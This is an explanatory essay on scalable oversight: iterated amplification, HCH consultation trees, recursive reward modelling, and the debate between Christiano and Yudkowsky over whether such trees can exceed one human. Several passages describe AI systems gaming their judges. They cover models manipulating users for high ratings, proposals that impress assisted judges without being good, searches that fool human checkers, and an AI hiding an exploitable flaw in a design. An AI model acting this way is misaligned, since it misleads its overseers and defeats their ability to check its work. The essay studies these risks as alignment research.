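# Can recursive human oversight of AI reach ideas beyond any single human?

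## What are consultation trees and recursive reward modelling?

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are proposals, both published in late 2018, for training AI on work that people can neither do nor check by themselves. In both, a person supervises a new AI system with help from earlier ones, and developers repeat this step many times so that the supervision can grow along with the system. Iterated amplification, in its basic form, trains the system to imitate a person who has helpers. Its ideal limit is a consultation tree, in which a person can put questions to copies of themselves, who can in turn consult further copies. Recursive reward modelling instead trains the system to search for results that a person with AI assistants will rate highly, whether or not any person would have thought of them. Researchers disagree about how far each method could take a system beyond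 its supervisors' ideas.

Both proposals respond to a difficulty with the training signal, which is whatever marks one output of a machine-learning system as better than another. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this signal can come from. In a game of Go, a program can work out who won. For labelling photographs or steering a robot by remote control, a person can demonstrate the task or rate the system's attempts. The paper describes economic policy, transit planning and the security of a large computer network as "beyond human scale", because no single person can do such work or take in enough of the situation to judge how well a machine is doing it.

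There are two obvious ways around this, and neither works well. One is to wait and grade an economic policy by several years of growth, but a system that gets its grades so late learns extremely slowly. The other is to train on a stand-in that is easy to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system strongly optimised for reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

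Training on demonstrations reaches its limit early, because a system that copies a person well ends up roughly as good as that person. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues more generally that teaching seldom leads to strongly superhuman results if the teacher must already know nearly the best way to act. Ratings can take a system further, since people can often recognize good work they could not have produced. But once the rater can no longer tell good work from bad, more ratings mostly teach the system what looks good. The paper's examples of things that are hard to rate are raw machine code, a folded protein, the internal activity of a neural network, and a new gene released into an ecosystem, whose effects show up only later.

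### Amplification, round by round

A person with capable assistants can usually do more than the same person alone. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M), the amplification of M, for the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to the current model M. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, H thinks of a subquestion, gets an answer to it from a copy of M, repeats this a fixed number of times, and then answers the original question. Dividing a task into parts that separate workers can handle, and then recombining their results, is called decomposition.

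Imitative amplification is the repeated training of M to imitate Amp(M). At the start M's replies are noise, so H ignores them and answers whatever H can answer alone. M learns to copy these simple answers. In the next round H can answer somewhat harder questions, because M now handles the simple pieces reliably, and M learns to give H's combined answer directly. That makes M a better assistant, so H can then answer still harder questions. At every stage Amp(M) is modestly better than M, and M is trained to match it.

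Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking, illustrates the step with an arithmetic problem in its guide *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. To work out 351 × 5,019, H can ask one copy for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019, get back 1,505,700 and 250,950, add one more 5,019, and report 1,761,669. Once M has learnt to produce such products directly, H can treat a multiplication of this size as a single step in a longer calculation.

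The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H chooses the subquestions and weighs the replies. Nothing outside this process scores the answers, so the human has to stay involved. But H doesn't have to handle every training question in person. Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict H's subquestions and final answers, and use it to generate most of the examples. They expect this second model to need much less data than learning the whole task would, because H's part in each question is small.

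The trained model also doesn't contain a consultation tree. Each round of training breaks a problem into parts only once, and the model may learn to reach the same answers in a quite different way, including through shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving a problem in separate parts can be far less efficient than solving it as a whole.

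### The limit of imitation: HCH

Suppose now that the training works perfectly. M then gives the same answer as Amp(M) to every question:

M(Q) = Amp(M)(Q) for all Q.

Mathematicians call such an M a fixed point of the operation Amp, meaning that another round of amplification and training would leave it unchanged. The equation also means that M's answer is the answer of a human who consults M. Each reply that this human receives is in turn the answer of a human who consults M, and so on, so replacing every M in this way leaves only humans.

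Christiano had already named this structure HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a repost of his 2016 piece, defines it through a thought experiment. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

A commenter on the post, Richard_Kennaway, asked where this ends, since nobody does any work if Hugh always passes the question on, and the machine is useless if he never does. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that it depends on Hugh's policy. Hugh should answer what he can and split up what he can't. For example, he might see that he could prove a mathematical conjecture if he had lemmas A, B and C, and ask for each separately. The copy who receives A may need three smaller lemmas. Eventually, copies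 get lemmas they can prove without help, and they pass the proofs back up.

This dependence on policy creates a weakness in HCH. A third commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that the defining equation may have many solutions, some of them strange. For example, an answer so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it word for word would satisfy the equation at every level of the tree. paulfchristiano agreed that unless the chains of questions end, specifying the human doesn't determine what HCH is, and somebody would have to rule out the bad solutions.

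Imitative amplification reaches HCH only if the model predicts perfectly on every possible input, which Hubinger says would require unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. Nobody can build HCH itself, so any real system only approximates it, and we don't know how closely.

### Weak and strong HCH

How much HCH can do depends on what people in the tree are allowed to say to one another. In weak HCH, they exchange only short questions and answers in plain text. This rules out some very simple tasks. Ought notes that such a tree could not sort a list of a million items, because nobody could give the list to the person at the top.

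Strong HCH gets around this with pointers, which are tags that stand for data without displaying it. The recipient can open a pointer or pass it along unopened. For example, H can receive a book as its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest, then send the rest down the tree without reading it. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger lets pointers lead to text of any size, which may contain further pointers, so a short message can carry an unlimited amount of text.

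Pointers can also refer to earlier conversations. H can go back to a copy consulted an hour ago and ask a follow-up question, or give a third copy access to that exchange. This is awkward with real people, because nobody can save a person's state of mind and restart it later. Ought works around this by giving the follow-up to a different worker, who reads the earlier worker's notes.

Writers have not used the name "HCH" consistently. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his programme, Zhu (2018) writes that most people took "HCH" to mean the weak form, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one. Zhu describes the strong form as people in boxes who can talk to each other directly and can read and write in a shared memory. Claims about what HCH can or cannot do are hard to assess without knowing which form the author meant.

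### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling builds on plain reward modelling, in which a person judges the results that an AI agent produces and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The agent then learns by reinforcement learning, using trial and error to raise the score that the reward model gives it. The person only has to say how good a result is, not how to get it. Leike and colleagues base the method on the assumption that, for many tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

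Recursive reward modelling extends reward modelling to results that a person cannot evaluate alone. In step 1, the user trains an agent, A(1), by plain reward modelling. In each later step k, the agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate results while the user trains the next agent, A(k). A(k−1) may summarise large amounts of data, find relevant facts, examine the inner workings of A(k), or solve a subproblem chosen by the user. An assisted judge is a human who evaluates an AI's work with this kind of help.

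Their main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. To reward it properly, the user would have to read each draft in full and judge its quality, which is slow and expensive when training requires a great many drafts. Assistants therefore help the user by summarising the plot, checking spelling and grammar, describing how the characters develop, and assessing the flow of the prose. Each task concerns one aspect of the book and takes far less writing than the book did, and most educated people could do it. The assistants are also trained by reward modelling.

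In this example the user divides up only the reading of the novel, not the writing. The author agent may plan the novel in any way, including ways no novelist would use, as long as the assisted judge likes the result. HCH also relies on decomposition, but there people split up the work itself and reassemble it.

The assistants must cover every part of the evaluation between them. If none of them checks whether the ending follows from what came before, the agent isn't penalised for an ending that doesn't, and Leike and colleagues warn that it may push a neglected aspect in an undesirable direction. They suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another criticise the proposal for what it leaves out. For the recursion to work, each assistant's task must also be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps evaluate. As k rises, the user does a smaller share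 of the judging and takes more of it on trust.

### Approval-based amplification, the case in between

Hubinger treats recursive reward modelling as another form of amplification, because the judge who trains the second model is a human with access to the first, which is what Amp(M) means. On this view, the methods differ only in what each new model takes from Amp(M), and approval-based amplification falls between them. In approval-based amplification, M produces a single answer, the assisted human says how much they approve of it, and training pushes M towards answers that win more approval. The approval covers only that answer, whereas recursive reward modelling can reward a long course of action and so can teach a strategy whose early steps help only later.

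| Method | What M learns from Amp(M) | Where candidate answers come from | What each judgement covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | To give the answer Amp(M) would give | The human, working with copies of M | No judgement: M copies |
| Approval-based amplification | To give answers that Amp(M) approves of | M | One answer |
| Recursive reward modelling | To earn a reward learned from Amp(M)'s judgements | M | One answer or a long course of action |

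Copying and approval differ less than the table suggests. Suppose the human always writes down an answer before looking at M's, then rates M's answer by how close it comes. M then scores highest by giving the answer the human would have given, and Hubinger notes that HCH could again be the limit of the approval-based method. Ratings therefore allow new ideas only if the judge is willing to approve answers they would not have written.

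### The two limiting trees

A limiting tree is the structure that a recursive scheme would approach if every round of training went perfectly. In the HCH tree, the person at the top has the question and consults other people, giving each a subquestion. Those people consult more people in the same way, and the answers pass back up. Every point in the tree is a human, so every idea in the final answer began with one human or came from humans combining such ideas.

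The tree for recursive reward modelling has the newest model at the top. This model aims to maximise the reward learned from the human just beneath it. That human judges the model's proposals with the help of an older model, which aims to maximise the reward learned from another human, who is helped by a still older model. Humans and optimised models alternate all the way down. Approval-based amplification has a tree of the same shape, in which humans also judge what the models propose, but with approval in place of the learned reward.

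In his overview, Hubinger writes that, unlike HCH, the tree for recursive reward modelling can consider "ideas that no human would ever produce". If he is right and the ideas are good, recursive reward modelling can draw on good ideas that no consultation tree of any size could supply. Hubinger infers this from the shape of the tree and offers no experiment or proof. Even if the tree can consider an idea, it may not recognise the idea's worth. A model that can propose a brilliant plan nobody had thought of can also propose a worthless one that happens to impress the judge. Scoring well through errors in the judgement, without doing the task well, is called reward gaming. Hubinger finds it hard to say what a tree containing optimised models would do, and far easier to reason about one that contains only people.

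paulfchristiano had a similar hunch in 2016, when he described versions of HCH that somebody could actually build. One of them rests on a prediction algorithm, which predicts what a human would say after consulting the system. Another, close to approval-based amplification, rests on a reinforcement learner that maximises the human's evaluation. Neither can be more capable than the algorithm underneath it. His guess was that the evaluation-maximising version could probably match its underlying learner and that the predicting version probably could not match its predictor, though he said plainly that he didn't know.

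### Reach and competitiveness

We can compare the schemes by their reach, which is the set of ideas that each can both produce and recognise as good within a stated budget of time and copies. Producing ideas is not enough, because a program that prints random letters will eventually print every idea. The budget matters just as much, because a tree can use it up quickly. If everyone in a tree asks ten questions, seven levels take about 1.1 million people and ten levels take about 1.1 billion. Ought counts the budget in calls to a worker who has fifteen minutes, and lets each worker decide how much of the remaining budget a subquestion may use.

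A scheme that reaches ideas beyond any single human can still lose out to a rival that takes fewer resources to build, so Hubinger separates two kinds of competitiveness. A method has performance competitiveness if the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI to do. It has training competitiveness if a developer with a reasonable lead over others could use it without losing that lead. The natural comparison for both is an unaided system, which its developers train directly for outcomes, without recursive human-assisted oversight. Such a system might learn from passed software tests or from profits, without anyone needing to understand how it achieved them.

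All of these designs are idealised, as their proposers acknowledged. Leike and colleagues present recursive reward modelling as a research direction that is not guaranteed to succeed, rather than a plan that would solve the problem if carried out. Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. They state that the results do not show whether people can divide up interesting real-world tasks. Zhu adds that no agent produced along the way thinks like HCH. The closest resemblance comes during amplification, when copies of an agent share out the parts of a task. Current laboratory practice only partly resembles these designs. Developers routinely train models against reward models learned from human ratings, and they use some models to help grade the work of others.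 But much of that grading has no human judge at each level, and much of the training rewards outcomes that a program can check.

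## Can a tree of humans work out what none of them could alone?

Everyone in an HCH tree is a copy of the same person, so the tree can outdo that person only through how the copies divide the work. Christiano calls the general problem of building a better policy A⁺ by using a weak policy A many times capability amplification. A policy here is any fixed way of turning questions into answers. Amp(M) is one such construction, with the model M as the weak policy.

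In a deliberately small example he gave in 2016, A knows the facts needed to tell whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, but cannot combine them into an answer. A person with access to A asks how people measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and reports that sugar is about six times more soluble.

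Christiano thought this should be easier than building a good policy from nothing, because each round starts from a policy only slightly weaker than the one it must produce. A⁺ can also be extremely inefficient. In his standard set-up, A answers in one second and A⁺ may take a day, which is enough time for up to 86,400 consecutive calls to A. An obstruction could stop the process. This is a line between weaker and stronger policies that no amount of amplification crosses. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano writes that how far the approach can scale seems to depend on whether large enough teams of humans can manage reasoning of any complexity.

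### Thinking for longer

Richard_Kennaway, commenting on paulfchristiano's post about HCH, doubted that delegation among copies of Hugh adds anything except speed. He wrote that, at best, Hugh would get the answer he would have reached alone, only sooner.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a related point about AlphaGo, a Go program that Christiano had offered as a model of amplification. AlphaGo looks ahead through possible moves to find better ones than its neural network would pick without looking ahead. Its developers train the network to pick those better moves directly, which makes the next round of looking ahead stronger. The rules of Go determine who won, which provides an outside check on whether the program is improving.

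Yudkowsky then imagines a Go network that has no such check but plays somewhat better the longer it runs. Training a second network to directly produce the result the first reaches after 100 steps, and repeating this, will not keep improving play if the original network eventually stops improving. The same limit applies to HCH, because its answers depend only on the opinions its humans settle on. Amplification therefore works only if the person at its base could become very capable given enough time.

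In a reply that Yudkowsky published alongside the argument, Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expects humans to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person has only a short time.

That is a claim about what one person could do with unlimited time, and also a claim that people with little time each could do the same by delegating. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* defends the claim about unlimited time by arguing that every difficult insight is a chain of smaller and easier ones. It gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. Suppose that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years. Suppose also that a person with an IQ of 160 needs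 100 years to make the progress that the first person makes in one, and that the same ratio holds between 160 and 140 and between 140 and 120. Then a person with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in

2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

The multiplication is right, but the ratios are assumptions. If the proof has even one step that a person with an IQ of 120 would never see, the ratio at that step is infinite and the conclusion fails. The argument also concerns a single person who remembers two billion years of their own work, while the case that matters for HCH is a chain of people who each start afresh.

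### What "beyond any single human" can mean

How well a group of people who each work briefly can replace one person who thinks for a long time depends on what they have to produce. An answer can be beyond any single human because it takes more work than one person has time for, combines several people's expertise, or rests on a concept that no one in the group can understand.

The case for the tree is strongest when a task is hard because there is so much to do. Suppose someone wants to compare 300 cities as places to live, with 20 neighbourhoods in each and 20 features of each neighbourhood. That makes 120,000 checks, which would take one person about 20 working years at twenty minutes per check. Copies can do the checks separately, other copies can summarise each neighbourhood, and the person at the top can choose among the summaries. Nobody needs to know much about anyone else's part,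 and the person at the top could follow everything in the final answer.

The FAQ goes much further, arguing that even weak HCH could do the mental work of an economy the size of the United States'. It reasons that a tree that can stand in for one person thinking for a long time can also stand in for a team of such people, and then for teams of teams. The argument is sound if a tree can stand in for even one such person, but that is disputed.

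Companies and research teams combine expertise every day. HCH starts at a disadvantage because its members are copies who all know the same things. They can specialise only by spending their limited time on different reading. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano concedes that such a group will lack the knowledge to solve some problems, including some that individual humans can solve. He hopes the group can instead learn a good policy for drawing on outside information, such as advice from human experts. So his arguments support combining expertise as long as each part is small enough to learn in the time available, or an outside expert can supply it.

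It is much harder to explain how a tree could handle a concept that no member can hold. In 2016 Christiano himself identified concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy of the person as the most interesting obstacle to amplifying humans. He thought the usual ways of organising collaboration mostly did not address this obstacle.

### From no calculus to general relativity

paulfchristiano gave his most concrete estimate of what a tree could do in reply to cousin_it, another commenter on the HCH post. cousin_it asked for the hardest problem a tree could solve if it had ten levels and each person had one day to think and could put ten questions to the level below. paulfchristiano replied that it was roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the people could also pass one another pointers. He added that the answer depended on the human and was hard to know, and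 that most people were less optimistic.

Counting the person at the top as a level, the tree contains

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 people.

At one day each, that is about 1.1 billion person-days, or 3 million person-years. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the later seventeenth century, and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, roughly 250 years later. The tree's labour equals that of about 12,000 people working every day throughout that period, so it probably has enough labour. Adding levels would also greatly increase the labour in theory. Thirteen levels would supply about 3 billion person-years, more than the FAQ's argument about Fermat's last theorem requires.

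The difficulty is that each person works for only one day. A billion of them, or nine in ten, are at the bottom level and cannot consult anyone. Each of these starts without calculus and has to settle a question. The person at the top has one day to choose ten questions, read the answers and write down the theory.

cousin_it objected that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. They asked for the thinking behind the guess, and for a description of a typical day at each level of the tree. Nobody in the thread answered. Adding people doesn't meet the objection, because if a subject takes a month to learn, a billion people with a day each will all stop at about the same early chapter. Somebody would have to show how people who have read only that chapter can still contribute to the later ones.

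Christiano had raised the same problem two years earlier. He imagined a group of people who had never encountered calculus and had to write a very good textbook on general relativity, with each person working for only one day. One day might not be enough for any of them to understand the theory. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people, who would somehow still have to write individual sentences that explained the theory correctly. He said this sounded like a hard problem. His later estimate amounts to a guess that the problem has a solution, but he did not describe one.

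The one-day limit comes from training. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, a model needs many examples to learn to imitate the workers, and developers could not collect enough if each took a person a month. He was much less worried about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, which he believed could do good things.

### The Hessian-free challenge

Christiano had asked Yudkowsky to name a task that Christiano's kind of system could not manage. Yudkowsky chose the task of inventing Hessian-free optimization. The workers in his tree also live for only one day. They are bright but start out knowing only concrete arithmetic, and by the end of the day they can understand algebra. Hessian-free optimization is a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error (its second derivatives) to choose better adjustments. It does this without writing out the full table of those derivatives,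 called the Hessian. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table would have a trillion entries.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization, a method with no simple everyday metaphor. A person can get some grasp of a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he knew of no comparable picture that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if one existed, he thought someone without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

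Even if the tree produces the method, one day of life seems too short for any worker in it to understand the method. The workers would instead be carrying out small steps that together amount to a program with the understanding they lack. Simple written instructions are enough for this, since people with pencils and a shared memory can in principle run any computer program by hand. Yudkowsky compares such a worker to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

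Having workers follow instructions blindly would let the tree do what none of them could alone, but would make it harder to control. The system was built out of humans because they have decent aims and would notice if something was going wrong. Yudkowsky argues that a person's good intentions affect only what that person understands. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, so the room as a whole carries on a conversation in Chinese. If the room orders a meal, the person inside cannot make it order the food they like. Similarly, workers who don't understand Hessian-free optimization cannot tell whether the tree is using it for good or for harm, even if they have permission to stop whenever something looks wrong.

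*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary tasks. An assistant driving a virtuous person to an important meeting might need to know whether it is acceptable to run over a pigeon, and the answer is different if the bird is the last male passenger pigeon. An assistant without the full context can't judge such side effects, but giving everyone the full context defeats the purpose of dividing the task.

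A tree of humans may be able to work somewhere between full understanding and blind execution, as real organisations do. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who signed as Eli, pointed out that companies produce work far beyond any one employee's abilities and usually go only moderately wrong. Eli's explanation was that executives understand the whole fairly well even though they know few of the details. A tree could work similarly if the people near the top could follow the plan in outline. But executives have years to learn their business, and an outline of a theory may not be enough to tell whether its details are right.

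### Christiano's replies

In Christiano's view, a system goes wrong because something in it is searching hard for results that nobody wanted. He planned to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing that kind of search, and then repeat. He did not defend the idea that a system made of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. He agreed that if the combined agents carry out a harmful search anyway, good intentions won't help and the plan is "back to square one".

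This could happen without anyone intending it. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes a group that asks what the user wants, gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Each question seems harmless, but together they lead the group to pursue a description that may be mistaken, without consulting the user again. Christiano concludes that the humans would need to know which kinds of search are dangerous, as well as being sensible. He considered this an unsolved theoretical problem.

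The danger is greatest where an answer seems to require insight. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, Christiano suggested that a group could replace insight with brute force by generating a huge number of candidate solutions and checking each one. But a search on that scale may also turn up a candidate that fools the checkers. Yudkowsky expected this to happen if a clever search looked for answers that ordinary people, with one day each, would approve. Christiano replied that a group may also be able to divide up the checking, and that a large group of checkers could be more capable than the search they are checking.

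He called the disagreement over whether people can divide up the thinking an empirical one about "the decomposability of cognitive work". He hoped to find simple, concrete tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and then test them.

### How long each person has

One commenter in the same discussion gave the example of working out how to copy a human mind into a computer and run it 10,000 times faster. They thought this would take at least the equivalent of a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist. They feared that the people in a tree would have to become "human transistors", each performing a tiny operation inside a larger mind that none of them understood.

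Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, would really fail to match one scientist working for a year. The commenter agreed that they could probably match him or her, since a week is long enough to spend a day or two learning what earlier scientists found and then add something. But the commenter doubted that 10 million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they acted like transistors in a computer. Those ten-minute sessions add up to about 190 years of thinking, but on this view the total matters far less than whether one person can take in the current state of the problem and still have time to work on it. Another participant worried that even a week might be too short for the most creative scientific problems, because each scientist could spend all of it catching up and then hand over to someone who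 had to do the same.

Some versions of the proposal give people far less than ten minutes' worth of material. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) describes workers who have between 15 minutes and a day and can read whatever they like, and others who may see only inputs from a fixed, limited set. Christiano wanted the limited set so that developers could check in advance that no message in it would corrupt a worker. He felt fairly safe with 100 million possible inputs, which Saunders equates to about ten words of ordinary English.

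Saunders points out that with so few possible inputs, developers could record the human's response to each one and replace the human with a lookup table. So anyone who doubts that a vast arrangement of lookup tables could do general relativity should also doubt that these workers could. Saunders also concludes that such a system no longer learns to reason as humans do. Instead, people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason in tiny steps, and the AI would learn those steps.

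Christiano's most direct argument about concepts that no one person can hold in mind is that a group can store a theory in pieces. One person can keep track of constraint A and another of constraint B, while a third works with "the theory that satisfies both A and B" without knowing what either constraint is. He claimed that this works for anything people can state formally, including calculus. Experts use intuition to reach conclusions quickly, but people could reach the same conclusions much more slowly by following the formal rules, and a tree of people can take the extra time.

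This is a good argument that a group can apply a concept none of its members understands, provided the concept has already been stated formally. Clerks with a rule book could differentiate functions without knowing what a derivative is. It is a weaker argument that the group could invent the concept, because someone or something has to pick the useful definitions out of an enormous number of useless ones. If a brute-force search picks them, Yudkowsky's worry about control applies again. Christiano acknowledged this too, and asked how a group that manipulates a theory purely by rule could tell whether the theory was only making predictions or doing something harmful.

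The FAQ acknowledges the same gap. It says that weak HCH would struggle to build a rocket if its people didn't know calculus, but that strong HCH could keep the accumulated knowledge in shared memory and use its people as workers, "much like ants in an ant colony". Zhu admits to being somewhat confused about how this would work in detail. The FAQ also lists, among the main open problems, whether people can safely divide up every task we care about without in effect building an artificial mind out of human transistors. So the defence of the tree's ability relies on an arrangement very close to the one Yudkowsky objected to, and that arrangement has not been shown to be safe.

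Christiano thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break a task like inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as transistors, and he expected good demonstrations within one to two years. For the hardest tasks, he expected only partial demonstrations, in which ordinary people would stand in for some branches of the tree and fill in the detail only when somebody challenged it. When another commenter asked two years later whether the demonstrations had appeared, Christiano said he didn't think so. He was happy overall with the progress on easier physics questions, which he believed raised basically the same problems, but said it was much slower than he had hoped. He invited the commenter to check again in a year and to count a lack of improvement as further evidence against him.

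## Can step-by-step reasoning replace expert intuition?

Inventing Hessian-free optimization would be hard for a tree because nobody in it starts with the idea. Expert intuition raises a different problem, because a person can have a skill without being able to explain it, which leaves no steps to divide among the copies. Zhu (2019) raised this problem in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, using Ramanujan as the example.

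The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, and was known for reaching them through flashes of insight. He credited his family's goddess and described visions of scrolls covered in mathematics. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of his claims. Zhu took this as evidence that explicit, verbal steps are enough to verify such results, but saw no reason to think that they could have found them, and knew of no later mathematician who reasoned in Ramanujan's style. If finding the results depended on that style, a tree might be able to check them all but not find them itself.

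### A flash of insight, taken apart

One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem.

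A commenter on Zhu's post thought this was less mysterious than it sounds. The numbers to the left add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to the right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. If the two are equal, then x² = n(n + 1)/2, which we can rearrange as

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, p² − 2q² = 1, and mathematicians have long known that its solutions come from the continued fraction for the square root of 2. The solutions begin with p/q = 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. The last gives n = 288 and x = 204, while 99/70 gives n = 49, which makes the street just too short. The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could see the link to Pell's equation within a minute and would then think of continued fractions almost at once.

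The same commenter brought up the story of the taxi numbered 1729. Ramanujan is supposed to have seen on the spot that this is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). But the mathematician Bruce Berndt, who worked through the proofs of the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, said Ramanujan had written this down years before. Berndt was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step of his results. The commenter concluded that anyone who could imitate today's best mathematicians could imitate Ramanujan too.

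This makes Ramanujan less of a special case, but it leaves open how a tree would imitate today's best mathematicians. The commenter attributes their speed to the hundreds or thousands of hours they have spent on one area of mathematics, which somebody who works for a single day doesn't have. It is also much easier to write down the steps to Pell's equation once you know to aim for it. A tree could try many rearrangements for a puzzle this small, but for a harder problem it would need a way to tell which ones were promising, and that is a large part of what we mean by intuition.

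### Knowing what another system knows

The term in Zhu's title comes from *Towards formalizing universality*, where Christiano tries to define when an overseer is better informed than the system it oversees. Suppose an AI proposes a computer design with a hidden flaw that would let an attacker take control. If the AI in any sense knows that the flaw would work, the overseer should know it too. Christiano called this property ascription universality, choosing the awkward name partly to signal that the definition was preliminary.

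We can find out what the overseer, A, believes by asking it. The system it oversees, C, may be any computation, including one that doesn't answer questions, so we have to ascribe beliefs to it from what it does. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, we can say it knows that 113,327 is prime. Christiano requires A to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to C, rather than choosing a single method. A method is reasonable, roughly, if it doesn't do the hard work itself.

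It would be too much to ask that A be closer to the truth than C on every question, because even someone who learns a true fact will sometimes change their mind in the wrong direction about something else. Christiano instead defines "better informed" from the viewpoint of an observer. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations and 𝔼ᴬ for A's. A epistemically dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ about what A and C believe,

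𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ].

A dominates C if, whatever the observer learns about A's and C's beliefs, their best estimate of X is what they expect A's estimate to be. Once they know A's estimate, learning C's doesn't change their own. A family of overseers is ascription universal if, for every computation C, the overseer matched to C dominates it.

Christiano's simplest example is a program, C, that has learnt to predict people's behaviour using a rule such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Bob bluffed in 20 of 40 recorded poker hands, and that his eyes twitched in 12 of the bluffs and 4 of the other hands. C learns that Bob twitches in 60% of his bluffs and 20% of his other hands. If bluffs are as common as before and Bob twitches in the next hand, C calculates a 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, chance that he is bluffing.

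An HCH tree with access to the record and the rule can compare the rule with the possibility that Bob twitches in 40% of hands whatever he holds. The record is about 32 times as likely if the rule is right. If the tree started with odds of 10 to 1 against the rule, the odds are now about 3 to 1 in favour, and a weighted average of the two possibilities gives about a 69% chance of a bluff. The tree has used everything C knew, along with its own doubts about the rule. An observer who shared those doubts would still estimate 69% after hearing C's figure.

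The calculation takes little work here because people can read the rule. Christiano wanted the work to stay low in general. He aimed for a tree with kN calls to the human, for some constant k, to dominate any computation that a tree with N calls could simulate. With k = 10, for example, a tree with ten million calls would have all the knowledge contained in any computation that a million-call tree could simulate. He assumed this in related work but didn't prove it.

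### What it costs to understand a method

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, questioned this assumption in a comment on Zhu's post. Dai guessed that to dominate an AI theorem-prover that reasons like Ramanujan, the tree would have to work out how the prover operates and then reproduce its reasoning. Dai found this plausible but saw no reason to expect it to be quick. The prover's algorithms might be badly tangled, and explaining why they work might require new theory, such as a good account of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The work required could grow faster than in proportion to N, or even faster than any power of N.

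Suppose the budget needed to match a computation of N steps grows as N². A budget of kN is then enough only if N² ≤ kN, which means N ≤ k. With k = 1,000, the tree could match computations of at most 1,000 steps, and a larger k would raise that limit but not remove it.

Christiano's own examples show why replacing intuition with step-by-step reasoning might have large drawbacks. In one, a program forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers. Each entry can stand for the probability that two particular events both happen, so known facts and the laws of probability rule out most tables. The program picks the remaining table with the largest determinant (a single number calculated from all the entries) and takes its forecast from one corner. If the forecasts are good, the rest of the table probably contains knowledge too, but nothing in the program identifies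 which event each row stands for.

The tree would have to search for a matching between rows and events that explains the whole table. Christiano hoped that this search would not be much harder than finding the program in the first place. But he conceded that an argument for why a method works may be much harder to find than the method, that a version people can follow may be much longer, and that some good methods may have no clean argument behind them. He was tentatively optimistic about AI systems that design new ones, because an overseer that understands the designer can learn why it trusts the design. He was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

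The most extreme case comes from cryptography. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, on ways of getting an AI to report what it knows, mention a kind of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. If it is possible, as many experts think plausible, people could run a scrambled program but do essentially nothing else with it. A tree could consult such a program without understanding it. Ordinary training may never produce anything so extreme, but if such programs can exist, it is hard to see how one constant k could cover every computation.

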